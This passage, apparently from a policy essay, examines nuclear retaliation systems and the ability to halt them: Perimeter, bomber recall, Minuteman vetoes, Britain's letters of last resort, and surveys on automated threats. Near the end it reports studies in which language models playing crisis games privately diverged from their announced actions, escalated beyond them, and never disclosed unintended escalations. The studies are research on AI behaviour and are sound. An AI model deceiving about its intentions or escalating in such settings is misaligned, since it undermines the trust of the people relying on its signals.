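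He also doubted that AI could judge an attack reliably. A Go program always has complete information about the board, but in a crisis an enemy may feed false information to the sensors, and fighting may destroy the satellites and communications the system needs. O'Brien thought computers would probably handle this no better than people, and perhaps far worse. AI has improved enormously since 2019, so his prediction looks much weaker now as a general claim about computers. But a more capable system still can't recover data that never arrives, and an enemy who knows how it works can prepare deceptions for it.

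O'Brien preferred simpler ways to keep control of the forces after a surprise attack. These included mobile command posts, an Air Force One that could refuel in flight, and ballistic missile submarines that carried a "Letter of Last Resort" with sealed instructions to follow if the government had been destroyed.

### Surviving an attack without giving up the stop

Lowther and McGiffin want retaliation to remain possible when the president is dead, cut off or out of time. An irrevocable system would achieve this, but it would also prevent a living president from changing his mind, and their argument does not justify that.

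| Arrangement | Can it respond if the leaders are dead? | Does it prevent survivors from calling off the response? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the president can order a launch | No | No |
| Submarine crews have sealed instructions | Yes | No |
| An automated force responds unless surviving officers stop it | Yes | No |
| An irrevocable system responds to its trigger | Yes | Yes |

A halt can even make it pointless for B to kill A's leaders, and give B a reason to keep them alive. Suppose that A's force responds by default and that each of four officers has an independent 20 per cent chance of stopping a genuine response. If all four survive, the response goes ahead 41 per cent of the time. If B kills two of them, this rises to 64 per cent, and if it kills all four, nobody is left to stop the force.

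This works only if the force itself survives. Hidden submarines or mobile missiles could wait for actual explosions, as Kahn's machine did, and give the officers hours to find out what had happened. The default also creates a danger, because a broken communications link could keep the officers from stopping a response to a false alarm.

A therefore needs an irrevocable system only if it fears that its surviving leaders will choose not to retaliate. That fear is most reasonable after a small attack. But an automatic nuclear response would also harm A the most in that case, because B could answer by destroying everything its first attack had spared.

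## What did nuclear states choose when they could keep or give up a way to stop?

The Soviet Union came closer than any other country to building a retaliation machine like Kahn's. Its engineers designed Perimeter, known as the Dead Hand, so that Soviet missiles could still launch after an American attack had killed the leadership. It entered service in 1985, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it still worked. However, living officers would probably have made the final decision to launch.

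### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). If the early warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the military high command, would call the top leaders together on a secure line. They could then send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but launched nothing, so they could send it without being sure of an attack. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leaders decided whether to retaliate. They might have chosen not to answer a single missile, or even a single explosion.

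The Soviet Perimeter system was designed to allow retaliation when nobody was left to order it. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes it with the help of Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it. A senior official had to switch it on during a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected any, it checked whether its link to the General Staff's war room still worked. If the link worked and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down, because somebody who could order retaliation was presumably still alive. If the link was down, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker.

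According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), special rockets would then have flown over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting launch orders directly to the missiles, so the local crews would not have been needed. In a test on 13 November 1984, one of these rockets relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both flights, but the test seemed unremarkable.

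Bypassing the crews made the response more reliable but removed many people who might have refused to fire, leaving only the officers in the bunker. The journalist David Hoffman mentions a handful of them in an article printed in West Hawaii Today (2012), and has said elsewhere that there were three. If all three had to act together, any one of them could have prevented the retaliation, but it isn't clear whether they had to.

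The people in the bunker had no stop button and did not need one, because they could prevent a launch by doing nothing. Yarynich insisted to Thompson that they "can" launch, not that they must. When Thompson asked what he would have done, Yarynich said he did not know.

### How much of it was automatic?

Blair's early account leaves less room for a decision. He wrote in 1993, after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated the Dead Hand, that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated. By 2007 he called it semi-automatic. A RAND study of accidental nuclear war also describes the system as automated, and lists a false indication from it as one of three ways such a war might start.

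Former Soviet officials contradicted one another about automatic launch in interviews with Americans in the early 1990s. Varfolomei Korobushin, once deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said Russia had a system that would launch all its missiles automatically. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on strategy, said the Soviets had considered such a system but thought it too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said they had designed one and that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

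Podvig, drawing on documents as well as memories, shows that in the 1980s some Soviet planners wanted an automatic mode that the leaders could turn on in a dangerous period, after telling the adversary. Too few leaders supported the idea, and the Soviets never operated the system that way. Thompson similarly reports Yarynich as saying that the high command had turned down several fully automatic designs. So the later accounts seem more reliable on the main point, that somebody still had to decide. But Podvig adds that nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers in the reserve command post had. If their orders were to launch whenever the conditions were met, they could stop a retaliation only by disobeying.

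### A doomsday machine that nobody announced

The Soviets did not tell the Americans about Perimeter. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it, and neither had the chief Soviet arms negotiator at the time. Hoffman recalls that Yarynich thought the secrecy was "utter stupidity", because a retaliatory system deters only an adversary who knows about it.

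Thompson gives two reasons for the secrecy. The Soviets feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system. The more important reason, in his view, is that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". After the United States put accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. A leader who thought he would lose the ability to retaliate might launch on warning, which means firing on sensor evidence alone, before the enemy's missiles land. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, and no missiles would be launched if the radar had only picked up a flock of geese.

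This flattering story comes from men who had served the Soviet state, but it fits Podvig's account of Soviet procedure, in which the leaders normally waited for explosions before launching. He says the Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, partly because its radars could not detect missiles early enough. The Soviets also needed only a few of their weapons to survive an attack. One document assumed that only about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Blair (2014) disagrees. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, he writes that the Soviets did adopt launch on warning, and that both sides doubted their ability to retaliate so much that they preferred to strike first.

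If Thompson's account is right, more certain retaliation made it easier for leaders to hold back, even though it didn't affect what the adversary believed. A state like A could get the same benefit. Its leaders would feel less need to act on a doubtful alarm if they trusted their force to respond after their deaths, whether or not B knew about it. But a secret system would not add to deterrence. The proposal to announce an automatic mode was an attempt to gain both restraint and deterrence, and it is the nearest known case of a government considering Schelling's advice for its whole nuclear force. The Soviet leaders saw the same crisis as the planners but preferred to keep a person in the bunker.

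### Bombers could turn back

American bomber crews could take off on a warning without starting a war. They flew towards the Soviet Union to a fixed point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. Blair, who had served in the unit that operated the American flying command post, says these points were at the edge of Soviet air-defence radar range.

The Soviets had heard the American account of this arrangement. In April 1958 they complained to the UN Security Council about nuclear-armed bombers flying towards their borders, and American officials answered publicly that the planes would turn back unless they were ordered to continue. The Soviets couldn't check this, because a bomber that had received the order would look just like one that hadn't until it flew past its turning point.

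An American bomber crew that lost radio contact would turn around. The Soviet Perimeter system used the opposite default because its designers treated lost contact with Moscow as evidence that the leaders were dead. The American default protected better against accidents, but an enemy who destroyed Washington quickly enough might have kept the attack order from reaching the crews.

The recall probably also made the bombers harder to destroy. A president who could bring them back could send them up on weak evidence, whereas he would have hesitated if every take-off meant war. In 1979 someone left a training tape of a full-scale Soviet attack in a backup computer, which later started up and sent the false data to the main American command centres. Before staff discovered the mistake, they took many precautions, all of which could be undone. The president's emergency command plane, for example,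 taxied, though according to a man on board it didn't take off.

Some of the American force could have been halted even after the war had begun. Blair writes that all the forces had special codes, kept in the same safes as the launch codes, for an order to cease their strikes at a set time. He was correcting Schlosser's claim that nobody could alter, slow or stop the American war plan once it was under way. The U.S. Department of Defense still says the command system must ensure the "termination" of nuclear operations as well as their start. But a termination order could stop only bombers and unlaunched weapons, not missiles in flight.

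### A destruct command for missiles

Leaving armed missiles without a way to be stopped after launch was a choice, since engineers routinely fit test missiles with explosives so that a safety officer can destroy one that goes off course. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, proposed something similar for armed missiles. He pointed out that in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had promised each other to make every effort to destroy or disarm a weapon involved in an accidental or unauthorised launch. Nearly twenty years later, American missiles still had no equipment for doing so, and Frankel could not find any official study of the idea.

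In Frankel's scheme, satellites or radar would detect the launch and a control centre would establish whether anyone had authorised it. If nobody had, the centre would send the missile a secret number by satellite, using a transmitter of no more than about 12 watts. Frankel wanted to destroy most warheads in space, midway through their flight, because the rocket's engines would probably have stopped before anybody could decide.

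The centre would also have to warn the target country and convince it that the warhead was gone. Disarming the warhead would have been the cheapest method, but the target country couldn't see that this had happened and might retaliate. Frankel thought a very small nuclear explosion high above the Earth would be more convincing, since satellites could detect its X-rays.

Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, had already refused to put destruct mechanisms on operational missiles. According to Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, it feared that the Soviets might learn how to blow them all up in flight. Amida also quotes the objection that agents with inside knowledge could use such a mechanism to turn the weapons into duds. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they disliked the extra complexity, which might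 make the missiles less reliable.

Frankel had a good answer to the fear that an enemy would guess a destruct code. A 32-digit binary number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy allowed 100 tries would have roughly one chance in 43 million. Theft is harder to rule out. Christopher Cooke, an American missile officer, gave the Soviets information about launch codes and attack options, which Blair says were the same throughout the nuclear force. An officer like Cooke might have sold destruct codes too. Frankel proposed splitting the codes and storing the parts in different places, so that a single spy could disable few missiles.

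He also proposed a second signal, a "disable code", which would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism. A president who had definitely decided to retaliate would send it, making a stolen destruct code useless. If he had launched on warning, he would hold the disable code back in case the warning was false. Frankel meant this as protection against spies, but it is also a commitment in Schelling's sense, because the president would give up his power to stop the missiles, though only when he no longer wanted it.

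The proposal could even have made the American threat to launch on warning more believable. An enemy may doubt that a president would launch hundreds of missiles after looking at a radar screen for a few minutes. A destruct command would give the president about 20 more minutes, while the missiles were in flight, to find out whether the attack was real, so he might be more willing to launch. To use invented numbers, say he would launch on a genuine warning 10 per cent of the time without the command and 60 per cent with it, but would lose his nerve and destroy the missiles in 20 per cent of those launches. The chance that the missiles arrive would still rise from 10 per cent to 48 per cent.

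The example depends entirely on how much bolder the president becomes. An enemy could use those 20 minutes to threaten or plead with him, and a president might launch only to frighten the other side, intending to destroy the missiles if it did not give in. Frankel mentioned this danger but thought forty years of nuclear history made it unlikely. The other side would see a false launch and might fire back before the warheads exploded in space. So stopping missiles in flight is much riskier than stopping them on the ground, even if it works.

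American objections to the halt, the closest real equivalent of A's stop button, were mostly that an enemy might operate it or that it might break the missile. Frankel's critics may also have worried that the enemy would expect the president to use it, but that is not among the best-known objections.

### Locks, votes and delegated orders

The United States put locks on many of its nuclear weapons, so a crew that has a weapon still needs a code to arm it. An article in War on the Rocks explains that these locks mainly prevent unauthorised use before the president has given an order. Once the crew receives the code with the launch order, the lock no longer prevents them from using the weapon.

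The armed forces were unenthusiastic about locks on nuclear weapons. Thompson writes that Robert McNamara ordered them for every one in 1962, but that Strategic Air Command set the codes to strings of zeros and the Pentagon did not find out until 1977. Blair says instead that the underground missile crews needed no unlock codes before 1977. On either account, the locks did little to restrain those crews for fifteen years. Naval weapons still had no locks when Frankel wrote in 1990.

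Presidents also gave commanders permission to launch if they could not reach Washington. Eisenhower signed letters giving this permission. Kennedy's advisers thought the letters invited an unauthorised launch, but he neither renewed nor revoked them. According to Blair, General Thomas Power, who headed Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he could order an attack if the lines to the president went down.

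Blair considered this delegation the American version of Perimeter, because the conditions were much the same: no contact with the national leadership and signs of nuclear explosions on home soil. The Soviets refused to delegate in this way and relied on a few officers in a bunker and a lot of machinery. The Americans relied on more people, each of whom could start a war. That made it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the president, but also harder for a surviving president to prevent it if he could not reach all his generals.

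Thompson says the United States told the Soviets all about its flying command post, which could send launch orders if the centres on the ground were destroyed. He calls it stabilising, though he offers no Soviet testimony that it deterred anyone. The letters themselves were top secret. Blair recalls that nobody in his unit had much confidence that the plane would survive an attack and get the order through, so the Soviets may have had more confidence in it than his unit did.

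The Minuteman missile force has something very like a halt that many people can trigger. Five two-person crews control each squadron of fifty missiles. If only one crew votes to launch, the whole squadron fires after a delay of at least 30 minutes, unless any of the other four crews vetoes it. If an attack has destroyed those four crews, the launch goes ahead.

The designers were guarding against a rogue or mistaken crew while making sure that a lone surviving crew could still retaliate. They let many people veto a launch, but only when just one crew had voted for it. If everyone who held the veto was dead, the launch would go ahead by default, so an enemy could not stop it by killing them. The Air Force generally prefers this kind of caution. Its rules for nuclear software make it much easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one, according to an article from the Arms Control Association.

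### A letter in a submarine

In Britain, the prime minister alone decides in advance how the country's missile submarines should respond if an attack destroys the government. Each new prime minister writes the decision in letters to the submarines' commanders, who may open them only after such an attack. The prime minister can tell them to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement, or to put themselves under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

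A prime minister can therefore use the letter to rule out retaliation before any war begins, without an enemy finding out. After attacking, the enemy can do little to change that decision because the prime minister is presumably dead. Only the commander could still refuse to follow the letter. In Schelling's terms, this is a rather weak form of uncertainty because the enemy is guessing what the prime minister wanted. But a chance of retaliation just above 10 per cent can be enough to deter an attack, and few attackers could be 90 per cent sure that the prime minister had decided against retaliating.

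The arrangement works less well if a prime minister reveals what they would order. In 2015 Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, said that he would never use nuclear weapons as prime minister. The head of the armed forces said publicly that it would worry him if someone with that view came to power. Corbyn never became prime minister, so no adversary had to decide whether to believe him.

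### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control that decision. Russia joined neither statement.

These promises cover starting a nuclear attack. They do not cover who may stop one, or until when, so a government could keep them with no way to recall its missiles. Perimeter, as Podvig describes it, might also satisfy them, since people have to switch it on and assess the situation before launch. A government that built the American dead hand could try to argue that a president who had chosen the responses beforehand was still in control, though the 2022 wording would make that difficult.

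Russia's doctrine has moved towards a faster response. The 2020 version allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data about a ballistic missile launch, and a 2024 amendment added massive launches of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig warns that these changes may be meant to make an attacker less certain, and that actual procedures have probably changed little. The doctrine permits a nuclear response without requiring one, so Russia's leaders can still wait.

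North Korea has gone further in public. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces says that if an attack endangers its command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". This could mean that a machine would launch the strike, or just that surviving officers have standing orders to do so. Like Khrushchev's talk of automatic rockets, the threat can be made without building such a machine.

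The United States is replacing much of its old command equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) calls this modernisation long overdue and examines how AI might be used in it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) says deterrence rests on a credible guarantee that American forces can strike "under any circumstances". The United States has put enormous effort into ensuring that its forces can carry out an order to strike, but it has never built a machine to guarantee that the order is given.

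### Before launch and after it

| Force | Who could prevent or stop the response? | Until when? | What did the adversary know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Leaders, by leaving it off; later, the duty officers | Launch of the command rockets | Apparently nothing in the 1980s |
| American bombers | The president, by sending no order or by ordering a halt | Bomb release, if the radio worked | The Americans had explained the turning points in public |
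| Minuteman missiles | The president; other crews, if only one crew had voted | Launch | By 1990 at the latest, that there was no destruct command |
| British submarines | The prime minister, in the letter; the commander, by refusing | Launch | That a letter exists, but not what it says |

These governments mostly kept a human decision before launch and gave up the ability to stop a weapon after it. Bombers were the main exception. They took hours to reach their targets, so there was time to recall them, and an enemy would gain much less from sending a pilot a false recall than from sending a command that blows up a missile.

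How long people had before launch depended largely on whether the weapons could survive a delay. In the 1990s a secret Pentagon investigation found that hackers could take over a transmitter used to send launch orders to American submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected order. The Air Force did not do the same for its Minuteman crews, because an attack might destroy their missiles while they checked. Lee Butler, who commanded the American strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, said that planners had built a system "structured to drive the president invariably" towards launching under attack. The president still had the right to refuse, but the planners had made refusing very hard.

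These cases don't show how much the power to stop weakens deterrence. No government changed only that power and then watched how its adversary behaved. The Americans had recallable bombers and unrecallable missiles at the same time, so the Soviets never faced the bombers alone. Perimeter was secret, so it can't have deterred the Americans, who did not attack anyway. The absence of a nuclear attack during the Cold War is consistent with the power to stop having no effect on deterrence, and also with it weakening deterrence a good deal but leaving both sides with enough.

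The Dead Hand did eventually become a public threat. In the summer of 2025, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev referred to it online during a quarrel with Donald Trump, and on 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. The threat did not silence Trump, but he was replying to a provocative post by Medvedev, who had no authority to order a launch. There is also no sign that either man had considered whether the officers in the bunker could refuse.

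## Do people believe a threat more when a machine makes the final decision?

A survey can come closer than history to isolating one feature of a threat, because researchers can show two groups the same crisis and change a few sentences for one of them. Schwartz and Horowitz did this with automation and found that British adults thought Russia more likely to carry out a nuclear threat if a computer controlled the launch. Members of Parliament thought it no more likely, but they were more willing to give in when a computer was in control.

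### A threat over Estonia

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended five years earlier, Putin still leads Russia, and his troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper, that they did not have him threaten a massive attack because people might not have believed it under any arrangement.

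In the first survey, half the respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that he had also announced a completely automated response, in which a computer would make the final decision. Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if its early warning system detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the second group also read that the automated system was on.

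Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, which directly measures the threat's credibility. They also said how strongly they would support Britain crossing it, and estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO did not cross it.

Russia is A here and Britain is B. Russia is threatening to use nuclear weapons first to keep land it has just seized, not to retaliate for an attack on its own territory. People have good reason to doubt such a threat, so a machine could do more to make it believable than it could if NATO were planning to destroy Moscow.

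### Two surveys of the public

Study 1 surveyed 800 British adults in September 2023. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more opposed to defying him, with 20 per cent strongly opposed compared with 10.9 per cent in the other group. But between 42 and 47 per cent in each group supported crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's treaty obligation and to a suspicion that Putin was bluffing.

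The automated threat did not significantly increase people's general fear of Russia, or their support for military spending or for keeping British nuclear weapons. But it raised their estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear use by over 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this could help Putin, since people who fear an accident may want to back down. That would make sense only if backing down removed the danger. The question was about mistakes that happen even though NATO has not crossed the line, so obeying Putin would protect Britain from them only if he then switched the system off.

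According to *Out of the Loop*, perceived credibility accounts for just over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down. Other factors, perhaps a dislike of facing a machine or a fear of accidents, must account for the rest. The breakdown is rough because the researchers randomly assigned the threats but could not assign people's beliefs about them.

Putin could also have gained much of his leverage from a speech, without automation. Everyone in Study 1 first read a version in which he warned NATO against attacking but did not mention nuclear weapons. After that warning, 35 per cent thought he would probably use one if NATO went ahead. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, 56 per cent thought so, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

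The two explicit threats differ in more than who decides. The automated version includes an extra piece of confirmed intelligence and an extra public announcement, which gives Putin more to lose by backing down. Its trigger is also broader, since deploying strike aircraft might be enough to set it off. Some of the 12.3 points may come from these differences.

Study 2 repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence that gave the computer the final decision, because designers of such a system might well include an override. They also removed the matching sentence about Putin. People again found the automated threat more credible. They were also somewhat less willing to defy it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

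### Why did MPs back down from a threat they found no more credible?

In October 2024 the polling company YouGov put the Study 2 wording to 117 MPs. Because there were so few respondents, Schwartz and Horowitz showed every MP the vaguer warning first, then both threats in random order.

| MPs' answers | Vague warning | Putin controls the launch | Automated launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
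| Unwillingness to cross it (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs thought Russia was about 39 per cent likely to use a nuclear weapon under either explicit threat, and their estimates of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly between the two. But support for defying Putin was about nine percentage points lower when the launch was automated, a net change of ten or eleven people in a group of 117.

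The size of automation's effect depends on how support for defiance is measured. When answers are grouped into support or no support, support fell by 13.3 percentage points between the vague warning and the automated threat, and automation accounts for about two-thirds of that drop. On the full seven-point scale, making the threat explicit reduced support about twice as much as automating it. A few MPs near the middle of the scale could produce this difference by moving just far enough to stop counting as supporters.

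Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the split. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, which is unfamiliar and impossible to bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would forgive them more easily for giving in to something unprecedented.

The first explanation works only if MPs dislike uncertainty itself. Someone who only weighs losses by their probability should treat a 39 per cent chance the same way however confident they are in that estimate. MPs gave only a single number, so the survey can't show whether they were less sure of it. The second explanation is plausible for politicians, but if it is right, the result is less useful to a government facing an adversary whose leaders don't answer to voters.

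The averages may also hide opposite reactions. Some MPs may have thought the machine more likely to fire and changed their minds about defending Estonia, while others thought the threat was a bluff and kept supporting defiance. Average credibility would stay the same while support fell. Or MPs may have expected a computer that fired once to keep firing, which the question would have missed because it covered only the chance of "at least one" weapon.

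*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider audience, calls the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest". That is fair, and the MPs' answers give a government good reason not to expect much from such a machine. The surveys also told all respondents that the automated system existed and was running, which a real government would have trouble proving.

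### Did respondents think anyone could stop it?

Study 1 could be read as a test of a machine that nobody can stop, and Study 2 as a test of one that somebody might stop. If that reading is right, the possibility of an override left the threat credible but made people less willing to obey it.

The surveys can't support this. They questioned different people five months apart, without randomly assigning them to one survey or the other. The effect on backing down was significant in only one survey, but two nearly equal estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The wording of the human-controlled threat also changed, so the automated threat was compared with something slightly different in each survey.

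Study 2 also did not mention an override, so many respondents may have assumed that there was none. But in Study 1, a respondent could accept that the computer would make the final decision and still think that Putin could switch it off the day before.

The effect on credibility may not have shrunk. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* reports a rise of over 13 points in a survey of more than 1,000 citizens. It does not name the survey, but the sample size fits Study 2 better than Study 1. If the figure is from Study 2, leaving out the computer's final decision did not visibly reduce the threat's credibility.

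Schwartz and Horowitz compared a force that waits for an order with one that fires by default. Their results support the idea that an automatic default makes a threat more believable, at least to the public. But no treatment in any of the three samples varied who could stop the system, how many people could, or how easily, so the results leave open how much of the gain would remain if people knew the system could be stopped.

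Study 1 suggests a rough limit on how much credibility a threat would lose if Putin alone could stop the automated launch. Russia should be at least as likely to fire as when he has to order the launch himself, because the automated launch would go ahead if he hesitated or could not be reached. Letting him stop it should therefore reduce credibility by no more than the 12.3 points that automation had added, unless an explicit statement that nobody could stop the machine would have added more. For the MPs, the corresponding limit is about half a point. The limit does not apply when many people can stop the launch. If any of twelve officers could do so, people might find the threat less credible than an ordinary one that depends on Putin alone.

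### Surveys about supporting the weapons

Other experiments on autonomous weapons mostly measure whether people want their own side to use them. *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes a survey of Americans whose attitudes depended a good deal on whether they thought the weapons made more errors than human-operated systems. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected respondents similarly in all four countries, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

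These results might help A's government predict whether its voters would accept a force with no halt. They are little help in predicting how B would react, because B may think a weapon unreliable and immoral and still believe that A will use it. B might even fear an error-prone weapon more.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers can simulate far more crises with language models than with people, and record whether a player carries out its threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an action and then privately chose one, which could differ from what they had announced.

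GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Opponents rated GPT-5.2 and Claude highly credible in about half of their assessments and Gemini in about a fifth. Claude was reliable when little was at stake, but in serious escalation it usually went further than it had announced.

Believable players did not necessarily get their way. Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of them. If a player threatens to respond to a nuclear strike and the opponent carries on fighting without one, the threat may have worked, but the 27 per cent excludes it. The figure is therefore closer to a measure of compellence (making an opponent back down) than of deterrence. Payne also reports in the main text that opponents de-escalated after 18 per cent of nuclear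 attacks, but an appendix gives 4 cases in 28, or 14 per cent.

In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents expected it to show restraint, pressed forward, and beat it in all four of its games against the other models. In the games with deadlines, it escalated sharply near the end and won six of eight. Gemini twice predicted restraint from GPT-5.2 just before GPT-5.2 struck. B could make the same mistake about A's officers if it assumed that they would stop the force because they had always done so before.

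Once a player in the games reached the nuclear rungs, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would accidentally replace the player's action with a more extreme one, and only that player knew. Such accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No player told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents tended to treat accidents as deliberate. This supports the worry that adversaries may not notice a loss of control, though the rules of these games hid the accidents from them. Players also couldn't cancel an accident, so the games can't show how a halt would have affected their threats.

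*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models recommend actions in 151 scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nuclear use alone never exceeded 1.9 per cent. The models chose threats much more often than use, but each question stood alone, so the benchmark didn't test whether anyone would believe a threat or whether a model would later carry it out.

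These studies do raise a doubt about the argument for automation. Schwartz and Horowitz reason that a computer won't take the consequences of a nuclear strike into account unless it is programmed to. That is true of a simple rule connected to a sensor, but GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games, even when it was losing. Accidents pushed two of its choices to that level. And when Jensen and colleagues gave a model the same escalation prompt five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. If A handed its launch decision to a language model, B might have to guess what the model would do, much as it would with an officer. All these models are now some way behind the best available, and newer ones may behave differently.

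In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) found that letting players send messages can also reduce conflict. Pairs of models chose in each round whether to attack, and 65 per cent of the games ended in war. This fell to 42.5 per cent when the players could send non-binding public messages. Nearly all the wars began in the first round, before either player could read a message, so most of the reduction must have come from the prospect of talking rather than from trust in the other player's promises. Players could not bind themselves to an automatic response, with or without a way to cancel it.

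### An experiment on the halt itself

Researchers could adapt the Estonian survey to test halts directly. Every respondent would read a scenario with the same crisis, weapon, trigger, number of announcements and confirmed intelligence. Only the sentence about who controls the response would change.

| Version | What respondents read | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The president must order the response | With 4: does the automatic default matter? |
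| 2 | The response is automatic; nothing about stopping it | With 3 and 4: what do people assume? |
| 3 | The response is automatic and nobody can stop it | With 4: what does one holder cost? |
| 4 | The president alone can stop it | With 5: what do more holders cost? |
| 5 | Any one of twelve officers can stop it | With 6: does the ease of stopping matter? |
| 6 | Three of the twelve must agree to stop it | With 4: is a harder halt as credible as one holder? |

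If each holder again had a 20 per cent chance of wanting to stop a genuine response, the response would go ahead 80 per cent of the time in version 4, 7 per cent in version 5 and 56 per cent in version 6. Respondents are unlikely to do this arithmetic. They may see little difference between one holder and twelve, or expect officers to obey their president whatever their formal powers. If so, letting many people halt the response would weaken A's deterrence much less than the simple model implies.

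The survey should ask separately how likely the force is to respond to a real attack and how likely it is to fire by mistake, since a good halt would lower the second more than the first. It should ask for a range as well as a best guess, which would test the explanation about uncertain MPs. It should also ask whether respondents believe the description of the halt and whether they think anyone would use it.

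Respondents would still have to say whether they would cross the line, because a credible threat can fail. Cebul cites a study of 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy, which found that none was a complete success. For the same reason, the survey should also ask respondents whether they expect to be safe if they comply.

Such an experiment would need more people than Study 1. If answers about the chance of nuclear use typically vary by 30 points around the average, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions would need about 565 people per version, or roughly 3,400 for all six. Detecting a three-point difference would need about 9,400 in total. There are only 650 MPs, so each would have to read several versions, as in Study 3.

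A laboratory game could then test what people do when they have something to lose. One participant would decide whether to attack for a cash gain. If they attacked, a program would take money from both sides unless another participant, whose own money was at stake, stopped it. The researchers could vary the number of people with a stop button and add occasional false alarms. They would learn how often attackers expected someone to stop the program, how often the button holders did so, and whether the holders could tell a false alarm from an attack. Losing £20 is far less serious than losing a city, so the rates would not carry over to a nuclear crisis. But the game could show whether attackers overestimate how readily twelve people will press a stop button.

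## Does being visibly able to stop make a crisis safer?

If B expects somebody in A to press a stop button, it has less to fear from attacking, but also less to fear from not attacking, because A can call off a strike that B did nothing to provoke. The calculations so far are mostly based on the assumption that B is waiting for a chance to attack. B could also go to war out of fear, because it expects A to strike first or to punish it whatever it does, or because the two sides' machines have already started fighting.

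### Punishment that comes anyway

Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" is a threat only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. This confidence that complying will prevent punishment is called assurance, and a target without it has no reason to obey.

In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that governments neglect assurances. He counts about thirteen times as many threats as assurances in American National Security Strategy documents since 1987. Depending on the count, American threats have worked 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, a poor record for the world's strongest military power.

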